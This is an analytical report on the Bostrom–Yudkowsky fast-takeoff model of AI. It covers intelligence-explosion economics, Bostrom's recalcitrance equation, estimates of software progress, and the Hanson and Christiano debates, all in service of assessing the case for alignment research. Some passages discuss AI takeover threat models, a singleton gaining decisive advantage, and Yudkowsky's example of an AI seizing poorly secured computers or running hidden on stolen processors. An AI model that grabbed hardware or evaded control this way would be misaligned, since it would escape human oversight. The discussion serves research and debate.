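# The Bostrom–Yudkowsky model of AI development, and whether the strong case for alignment research needs it

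## What are the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model and the strong case for alignment research?

The Bostrom–Yudkowsky model of how artificial intelligence will develop is named after the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It predicts that AI will pass quickly and abruptly from about human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. This transition is usually called "takeoff". In the model, one project makes the transition, and its system then determines the future.

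Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote much of the early literature on why this work matters, so it is easy to assume that its importance depends on their picture of takeoff. Whether it does is a question of logic as well as forecasting, because another argument could show that the research is important even if their picture is false.

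### Where the model comes from

The root idea predates both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the idea from Good through Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the "singularity" to Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI).

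Good's passage gives no time scale and mentions no rival projects. Yudkowsky added the claims that the change would be fast and that a single AI would come out ahead. In the "default scenario" of his early writing for the institute, the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would have "nearly absolute physical power over our world" because it could improve itself so fast. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. A better guide is his side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they then shared, which they later turned into a book. Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for a single AI going from unimpressive to overwhelming in a short time, perhaps weeks. Hanson, who was never persuaded, had opened with a post about tools that help to improve other tools, in which he said that storms of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

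Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the picture its standard academic form. His takeoff chapter draws a curve of the system's progress, and *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, lists the landmarks on it in order. The system passes human level, then reaches a "crossover", after which most of the input to its further improvement comes from the system itself. Later it matches the whole of human civilisation, and finally it reaches strong superintelligence. The summary treats the shape of the curve as probably an example rather than a prediction. Bostrom also gives an equation for the rate of improvement, and claims that unless projects collaborate extensively before the takeoff, one of them will probably go through it alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let one actor take control of the world. He calls the order that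 would follow a "singleton", a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

The joint label comes from a critic, the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he asked whether people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people at any other time, a hypothesis he called the hinge of history. He described a "fast takeoff story associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky", in which people will likely develop human-level AI this century, and it will likely turn into superintelligence quickly. If the superintelligence "wins", its goals settle the entire future of civilisation. If humanity "wins", the future goes to whoever controls the superintelligence, which could be everyone or a small group. MacAskill brought the story up because it implies that the hinge is now, which he found too unlikely to accept.

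The story, as he tells it, predicts a decisive moment that could go well or badly. To conclude that AI is dangerous, you need a further premise about what the system's goals will be.

### Four claims that can come apart

The model bundles at least four claims:

1. *Speed.* The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes little calendar time. "Little" needs a number, and the numbers in the literature run from minutes to a few years.
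2. *Discontinuity.* Capability jumps far above the level that the earlier trend predicted.
3. *One project far ahead.* A single developer makes the passage while everyone else is still well short of it.
4. *Control by the winner.* The leading system, or whoever commands it, can settle the long-run future, and does.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. If AI capability doubles every few months for years, and everyone can see the trend, the last stretch may take under a year without departing from that trend. That would be speed without a discontinuity. An unexpected insight could also lift a mediocre system to human level overnight, with further improvement then taking forty years of hard work. That would be a discontinuity followed by a slow takeoff. Several companies could advance together within the same twelve months, which would be speed without a lone leader. And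 a project could be far ahead and still have to buy electricity and obey court orders, so a technical lead doesn't automatically give it control.

Control of the future can also come without the other three. Alongside the takeoff story, MacAskill presents a more general view, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, that the most pivotal time is when people learn to engineer the motivations and values of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. That view requires neither a short takeoff nor a single laboratory.

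Bostrom hedges the four claims more than Yudkowsky does. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but his "moderate" takeoff could last years. He predicted a single winner on the condition that there was no extensive collaboration beforehand. He also gave a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. Such a world might arise by itself, or people might aim for it because they think it safer. Bostrom asked what would happen there to wages, capital and population once cheap substitutes for human workers arrived in a short time, and whether a singleton might still form after the transition. He therefore treated a world of several powerful AIs as a serious possibility, though perhaps not a stable one.

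Yudkowsky's view is starker. In a 2021 debate with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects gradual change, he said he mainly expects the world economy to keep growing at 5% a year, with no period of wild growth, until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He grants that every technology has precursors, and that anyone who looks can find a step in any process that seems continuous. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect on the world. He also objects when readers treat one of his concrete stories, such as a hidden copy of the AI on stolen processors, as essential to his view. He tells these stories to show that smooth inputs can have abrupt results.

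Discontinuity therefore matters much more to Yudkowsky's version than to MacAskill's summary, which requires a quick transition and a single victor but includes no claim about trends. An objection to sudden jumps may apply directly to Yudkowsky's version but not to much of what Bostrom wrote.

### What "slow" means

Few words in this debate have caused as much trouble as "slow". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets two definitions side by side. Bostrom's is a matter of duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between the last two.)

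Christiano proposed a different test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense involves faster growth than the modern world economy has ever sustained.

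Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence, whereas Christiano defines it by the order of two events in the world economy. Christiano also forecast that the gap between AI strong enough for something like 50% annual growth and AI strong enough for 100% would probably last years, rather than months or decades. If the whole takeoff also takes years, Christiano's slow takeoff is Bostrom's moderate one, which falls inside the range that Bostrom thought likely.

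A worked example makes the point better than the definitions do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. Hold human output at 100 and start when AI contributes a little over 1:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
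| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Over the four years before it, output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling. If human output grows at an ordinary 3% a year, total output more than doubles in those four years. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff. Yet people living through it would see AI grow from a negligible share of the world economy to three quarters of it in five years, with normal-looking growth figures in the first year.

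The test can also go wrong in the other direction, because world output depends on adoption as well as technology. Yudkowsky points out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was bureaucracy. If regulators, habits and supply chains slow the adoption of AI for long enough, capability could rise smoothly to superintelligence before the economy completes a four-year doubling. Under Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff even though the technology never jumped.

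Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, so progress compounds early. A sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have plenty of time.

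That worry seems right, so this report uses two separate terms. A fast takeoff is one that takes little calendar time, with the time scale stated, and a discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend. People can disagree about either without disagreeing about the other. The camps also overlap. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the dispute, Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave about a one-in-three chance to a takeoff that is fast by his own test.

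### The strong case and the modest case

People who call alignment research important may mean very different things, and "the strong case" has no settled definition. The definitions here were chosen for clarity.

The *strong case* is the claim that alignment research is among the most important work there is, because misaligned AI could permanently end human control of the future and work done now can lower that risk. The *modest case* is the claim that alignment research is worth doing as ordinary engineering, to make products reliable and prevent limited harm. For example, a company has reason to stop its billing assistant from inventing refunds, whatever it believes about superintelligence. If every argument that AI could permanently end human control failed, the modest case would still hold, but it wouldn't be enough to support the strong case.

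The word "permanently" is important here. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns the same kind of outcome, the full disempowerment of humanity, and counts it as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A disaster that killed many people but left the survivors in charge wouldn't qualify.

The strong case doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022. MIRI holds that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. One can accept the strong case near either end of that range, as long as work done now also lowers the risk, which is the second half of the definition.

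Extreme pessimism can undercut the strong case for alignment research, just as optimism can. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that even developers who saw the danger and tried to align their system would fail. Someone completely convinced of this should try to stop AI development and has little reason to fund alignment research.

### Necessary and sufficient premises

A premise is *sufficient* for a conclusion if its truth guarantees the conclusion. It is *necessary* if the conclusion can't be true without it.

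Suppose you decide to buy a smoke alarm because the wiring in your house is old and could start a fire. Then an electrician inspects the wiring and finds it sound. Your argument for the alarm has failed, but you should probably still buy one, because the house also has a gas cooker and a teenager who burns candles. Bad wiring was a premise of your argument, but it wasn't necessary for your conclusion. It is necessary that the house can catch fire and that the alarm would go off while there is still time to act. Bad wiring wasn't sufficient either, since it gives you no reason to buy an alarm that nobody in the house can hear.

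Even if the strong case for alignment research doesn't need the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model, the model could still affect it. The strong case claims that alignment research should rank above other uses of the money, so a lower probability of catastrophe could defeat it. Misaligned AI might still end human control without a fast takeoff, but this may be so much less likely that other work deserves the money first.

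The Bostrom–Yudkowsky model is not sufficient for the strong case. All four of its claims could be true even if giving a system the right goals turned out to be easy, or if no research done beforehand made any difference. Whether the model is necessary is harder to judge. It is necessary only if the strong case fails whenever any of the four claims is false, for example because takeoff is smooth or five laboratories are in a close race. To show that the strong case needs the model, a critic has to show that in every such scenario alignment research would not be among the most important work, because misaligned AI could not take permanent control, is too unlikely, or could be corrected well enough along the way.

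## Why might AI improve very quickly once it reaches human level?

The case for a short takeoff rests on I. J. Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine. In a present-day AI company, the loop would run like this:

1. A company trains a model that can do much of what its own researchers do: write code, propose changes to the training method, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. The company runs many copies of the model, which together find better algorithms faster than the human staff did.
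3. Using those algorithms, the company trains a more capable model on the same chips.
4. The new model is better at research, so it finds the next set of improvements sooner.

Human level matters because adding researchers is harder than copying software. A laboratory that wants twice as many good researchers has to find, hire and train them. Once software can do their work, the laboratory can copy it onto any spare chip and apply each improvement to every copy.

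I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But each round of research uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the remaining ones are hard enough, a better researcher may take longer to find them than its predecessor took to find the easy ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point against Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that self-improvement may stall for lack of some input that AI can't supply.

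Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous growth, according to a 2026 note by two of the paper's authors for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper instead uses the term *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI's own contribution is enough to keep speeding up progress while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. AI can speed up AI research a good deal without meeting that condition.

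### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom puts the contest between better researchers and harder problems into one line:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is how fast it rises. $O$ is *optimisation power*, the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. $R$ is *recalcitrance*, how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence.

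Before takeoff, $O$ comes from human developers. After the crossover, it comes mainly from the system, so $O$ grows as $I$ grows. How quickly $I$ grows then depends on how $R$ changes.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let optimisation power equal $I$, and start from $I = 1$ with growth of 1 per year.

| Recalcitrance as $I$ rises | Growth equation | Years to $I = 100$ | Years to $I = 1{,}000$ |
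|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | $dI/dt = I^2$ | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt{I}$ | $dI/dt = I^{1.5}$ | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| Stays constant | $dI/dt = I$ | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Rises as $\sqrt{I}$ | $dI/dt = \sqrt{I}$ | 18 | 61 |
| Rises as $I$ | $dI/dt = 1$ | 99 | 999 |

If recalcitrance falls as $1/\sqrt{I}$, for example, reaching level $I$ takes $2(1 - 1/\sqrt{I})$ years. Reaching 100 therefore takes 1.8 years, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes about seven more weeks. At two years the formula gives infinite intelligence, which no real system can reach, so recalcitrance must stop following this pattern at some earlier point. All five curves are continuous, though a fast one could look like a jump if measured only once a year.

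The length of a takeoff depends on its starting speed as well as the shape of the growth curve. Suppose recalcitrance rises as $\sqrt{I}$, but automating research initially makes progress ten times as fast. The hundredfold rise then takes 1.8 years instead of 18, even though percentage growth slows throughout. A takeoff can therefore be short without being an explosion in the mathematical sense. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a "reproduction number", much like that of an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing this number, and a system can cross the threshold of 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

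Yudkowsky posed the problem in similar terms a year before Bostrom's book. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to develop better hardware or algorithms for thought. As part of his evidence that these returns needn't fall off steeply, he noted that natural selection produced humans from apelike ancestors without exponentially more selection pressure, and with a brain only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is some evidence that better minds aren't prohibitively hard to find from roughly our starting point, but it is weaker evidence about minds far above ours, which evolution never produced.

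His conclusion about timing was stronger than this argument supports. In 2008 he wrote that "post-criticality, self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses this line as a standard statement of the fast-takeoff view. "Criticality" comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself once each fission causes at least one more. But a growing reaction could double every second or every decade.

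### Do improvements get harder to find?

Bostrom's model is close to the top row of the table. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim supported by evidence that is far from extraordinary. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

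He also objects to assuming that any burst of growth will continue. In 1960, a well-known model fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing for decades. Advocates of an intelligence explosion have to show that growth will stay fast across several orders of magnitude, not just that it is fast now.

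Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that researchers find the easy ideas first, just as people fishing in a pond catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. Even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

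Bostrom and Thorstad disagree more directly about Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom supports his assumption that recalcitrance falls by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he thinks fits the historical record. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, the effort per unit of gain must be falling as $1/I$. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and capital. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

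That conclusion doesn't follow on Bostrom's definition. Forty-three years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors about three million times. By the end, eighteen times the effort produced yearly gains about three million times as large, so the effort per added transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold. The effort per *doubling* had risen eighteenfold. With these numbers in Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance falls as roughly $1/I^{0.8}$ instead of $1/I$, and growth is still explosive. Thorstad is right about the history, but his correction weakens Bostrom's argument much less than he thinks.

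Thorstad's stronger argument is that growth in transistor counts isn't growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This is partly an artefact of the scales used to measure performance. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a fixed gain in points multiplies the expected odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by those odds.

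Bostrom's equation is defective because it gives no unit for intelligence, $I$. A chess program's growth may be exponential when measured in calculations per second but linear when measured in Elo points. Whether intelligence "explodes" therefore depends on the scale, and for the feedback loop the relevant scale is how much the system contributes to AI research.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the missing unit one of his complaints, but his main target is the recalcitrance term. With constant recalcitrance, Bostrom's model gives exponential growth. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, just as optimisation power does:

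$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{aI + b}{cI + d}$$

As $I$ gets large, the constants $b$ and $d$ become negligible and the right-hand side approaches $a/c$. Intelligence then rises by about the same amount each year, as in the bottom row of the table, so there is no explosion.

Benthall then looks for reasons to expect high recalcitrance in prediction, which he considers essential to almost any intelligent task. A system can compute its predictions more accurately only until the computation is exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can intelligently improve its prior assumptions only by learning from data, and it has to interact with the world to get new data. Benthall concludes that a system rewriting its own code will soon need more chips and more data, and that both may get harder to obtain.

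These limits are real, but they slow progress only when a system gets near them. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers evidently started far from the limits, and nobody knows how much room for improvement remains. Benthall also assumes that the system works alone, but an AI company would have a strong incentive to buy more chips for an AI that was its best researcher. He grants that his argument isn't decisive.

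### Bottlenecks

A process can also slow down because one part of it can't speed up. Thorstad gives the example of a computation in which nine tenths of the work can run arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't run any faster. The whole computation then gets at most ten times faster. An AI that writes code in seconds would gain little if each experiment still took a month.

Luuk simulates this idea with an artificial researcher that chooses hypotheses to test. Greater intelligence makes the researcher more likely to choose a productive hypothesis, but doesn't shorten the tests. A researcher that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, can't be more than nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, however hard the problem is. Even a researcher that always picked the best hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish in the simulated physical setting, compared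 with 9.4 in the digital one, where each test was a hundred times faster.

Part of this result comes from the model's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis. Good scientists also invent more efficient tests and get more out of old results. Still, a superintelligence would probably need slow laboratory work to develop new medicines, while AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker there.

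This limit is weaker but still present, because AI experiments need computing power, usually called compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold without a similar increase in chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments. They might make up for this by designing much better experiments, or by learning more from small ones.

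Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far cognitive labour can replace compute. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Nathan Lambert is sceptical of an intelligence explosion because he thinks friction will slow AI's self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he accepts that models will become central to their own development, but expects more loss and repetition as companies add more compute and agents. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

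### Could software improve without more hardware?

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better algorithms and data alone could cause a *software intelligence explosion*, which wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. Their argument also addresses Thorstad's objection, because the model they use already includes the growing difficulty of research.

How quickly AI would improve depends on the returns to software research and development, $r$. Doubling researchers' total input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by $2^r$, so efficiency doubles if $r = 1$ and quadruples if $r = 2$.

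When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on $r$, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If $r$ is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress accelerates, if the workforce grows fast enough. In Thorstad's semiconductor figures, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the transistor count doubled more than twenty times. That implies an $r$ of about 5, even though economists cite the industry as a prime example of declining research productivity.

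For AI software, the estimates are lower and much less certain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input, as earlier work had done. Their central estimates of $r$ were above the threshold of 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but so uncertain that $r$ could plausibly be below it.

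They also estimated $r$ from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In continuous annual rates, compute grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at 1.1. Weighting compute at two thirds and staff at one third gives input growth of about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an $r$ of about 0.96, very close to the threshold of 1.

Another problem is that these estimates describe a period in which compute and labour grew together, while a software-only explosion is supposed to work with a fixed stock of chips. Under a standard assumption about how the two inputs combine, only the third of the input that comes from labour would keep growing. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of $r$ by three, which puts all of them below 1. If sustained progress strictly requires experiments, the explosion fails whatever $r$ is.

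But some of the errors point the other way. The estimate counts only the companies' own inputs. Including academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimate of $r$. The model also assumes that progress comes from running more AI researchers, but the AIs might also become much better at research. And economists designed the model for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, so using it for inputs that grow by orders of magnitude is a long extrapolation. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

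In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years into one at about 20%. They measure progress at recent rates, from compute and software together. Their most likely outcome is therefore a year or so of very rapid progress, which is much slower than Yudkowsky's scenario of weeks. Their paper isn't independent support for Eth and Davidson's, because both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The forum version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges this.

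The assumption of fixed hardware also need not hold, because better AI earns money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the technological one and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if automation spreads quickly enough to the remaining tasks. This weakens the compute objection to an explosion, but the economic loop requires new factories and power stations, so this kind of takeoff takes years.

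### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct estimate. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three numbers:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first is the return to research, as before. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Each describes one step in the loop, and a low value for any of them lowers the product. For example, a shortage of compute for experiments would lower the second number.

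They quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are. They find that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI engineers say the tools speed them up, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, which are AIs that write and run software with little supervision. Over a ten-point rise, 9% per point multiplies research productivity by about 2.4, and 15% by about 4. So the loop already makes a substantial difference, but it is only about three fifths as strong as it would need to be to sustain an acceleration by itself.

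The return per point has been rising recently, and the authors don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The 9% figure rests on reported speed-ups, which may not match real ones, and the METR note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. There are no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers, which is perhaps the most informative number. The companies could supply most of the missing information, and the paper ends its survey of the evidence with a list of requests to them.

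Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. AI may be much better at some parts of the work than others. It might rapidly improve the low-level code that runs on chips, which can be tested quickly, but do little for the basic design of models, where testing an idea is expensive. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall at the part that AI couldn't help with. If the chip code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even perfect code would only double the speed. The METR note considers several such reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" remains possible.

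An AI system could also get better at AI research without getting much better at everything else. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities, as distinct from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. A system could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, but much more slowly at diplomacy, business or laboratory biology, where it lacks data. Superintelligence requires both kinds of capability, so a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could begin and still fall short of it. How far short depends on how well skill at improving algorithms carries over to other work, and nobody has a good measurement of that.

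## Would the change come as a sudden jump by one project?

A feedback loop could make takeoff short without making it sudden, and since every leading company can run it, the loop alone is no reason to expect a single winner. The claims that AI will jump far above its earlier trend and that one project will be far ahead therefore need separate arguments.

The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes two reasons for expecting a jump. One is self-improvement, and the other is a threshold in general intelligence past which a mind suddenly becomes able to do far more. Such a threshold could produce a jump even if no AI ever worked on its own design.

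### The missing gear

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a threshold is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that this "lightly suggests" a threshold, as if general intelligence were a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is added.

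Yudkowsky had good reasons to say "lightly". The two lineages separated millions of years ago, which left time for many improvements to add up. Evolution also can't build a mechanism that is useless until its last part is in place, because every intermediate animal has to survive. If there was a decisive late change, Yudkowsky guessed that it involved the brain's ability to model itself, or perhaps motives such as curiosity. He admitted that a change of motives wouldn't imply a similar jump in AI.

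In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight...*, a post from the week before, Yudkowsky described three ways in which steady effort can have sudden results. In a cascade, one improvement makes others possible. Farming produced surpluses, surpluses supported cities, and cities made specialists and scribes possible. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. With 57 layers, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas it would have died out at an average of 0.9994.

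An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easy to solve, as calculus did. Insight is the mechanism most relevant to the idea of a lone leader, because programmers who understood something basic about intelligence could suddenly pull ahead of everyone who didn't.

A sudden gain in computing power might have a similar effect. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It might then take over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rent some. Even if 10,000 times as much hardware made it only ten times faster, the planned improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and the AI could use the extra hardware for every later improvement too.

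The reactor is a weaker analogy for a sudden jump than it looks. Crossing the threshold changed the eventual outcome but had little effect over the next minute. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings. As one reader of the post pointed out, he also knew beforehand which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. No theory of intelligence allowed a comparable prediction in 2008, and none does now.

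Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or improve extremely fast, because a takeoff at human speed would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But as another reader objected, growth rates vary continuously, and no special value separates slow growth from fast. Bostrom's equation gives takeoffs of every length between the extremes.

### Hanson's reply

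In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, Robin Hanson (2008) argued that history was evidence against Yudkowsky's theory. He took the theory to predict that the great accelerations of the past came from changes in the process of improvement itself, such as sex, writing and science. The last three accelerations he recognised were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few farmers could read, and what scribes wrote didn't help anyone grow crops. He guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He asked why, if such changes hadn't caused the earlier accelerations, we should expect one to cause the next.

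Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to derive those predictions. He was interested in how fast a process finds better designs, which counts of people or goods measure poorly. For example, a new breed of wolf that hunts better but needs more food may replace the old breed and leave fewer wolves. Hanson answered that if the theory couldn't be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data for it. I think Hanson's point is stronger, because if historical evidence can't count against a theory, it can't give the theory much support either. Yudkowsky's remaining evidence was the rise of human intelligence, which he described as a sample of one.

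In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson also argued that an AI project would need some enormous advantage to make up for working alone, because it would have to out-invent a whole world of projects that learn from each other. He compared this to programming languages, which improve faster when they have many users because more people find and share improvements. Yudkowsky pointed out that one species had beaten all the others. Hanson replied that humans couldn't share their innovations with other species, whereas companies can hire each other's staff.

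Yudkowsky expected the first real AI to be a one-off prototype from a research project that might use published ideas without sharing its own. He observed that companies either publish their research or keep it secret, and he knew of none that traded secrets within a closed group. Hanson thought that companies did trade secrets in practice. A Silicon Valley software company knows that departing employees will take its secrets with them, and it accepts this because it gains from other companies' leaks.

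Hanson described one case in which a single project might leap ahead: scanning a human brain and running it as software. The software wouldn't work at all until the copy was correct, but then it would work as well as the person did, and its owner could make more copies. If computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could suddenly have a huge workforce. Hanson considered this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to be the last part to become affordable. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that a sharp threshold could put one project far ahead, but disagreed about whether AI in general has such a threshold.

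### Christiano and the slightly worse version

In 2018, Paul Christiano made a more general argument for gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal, so large effects should come before overwhelming ones. This idea is behind his definition of a slow takeoff.

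Christiano also made the argument in terms of money. If a project can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the economy, and made very large profits for half a year. He expects companies to see this coming and invest heavily, leaving few large gains for a latecomer to make all at once.

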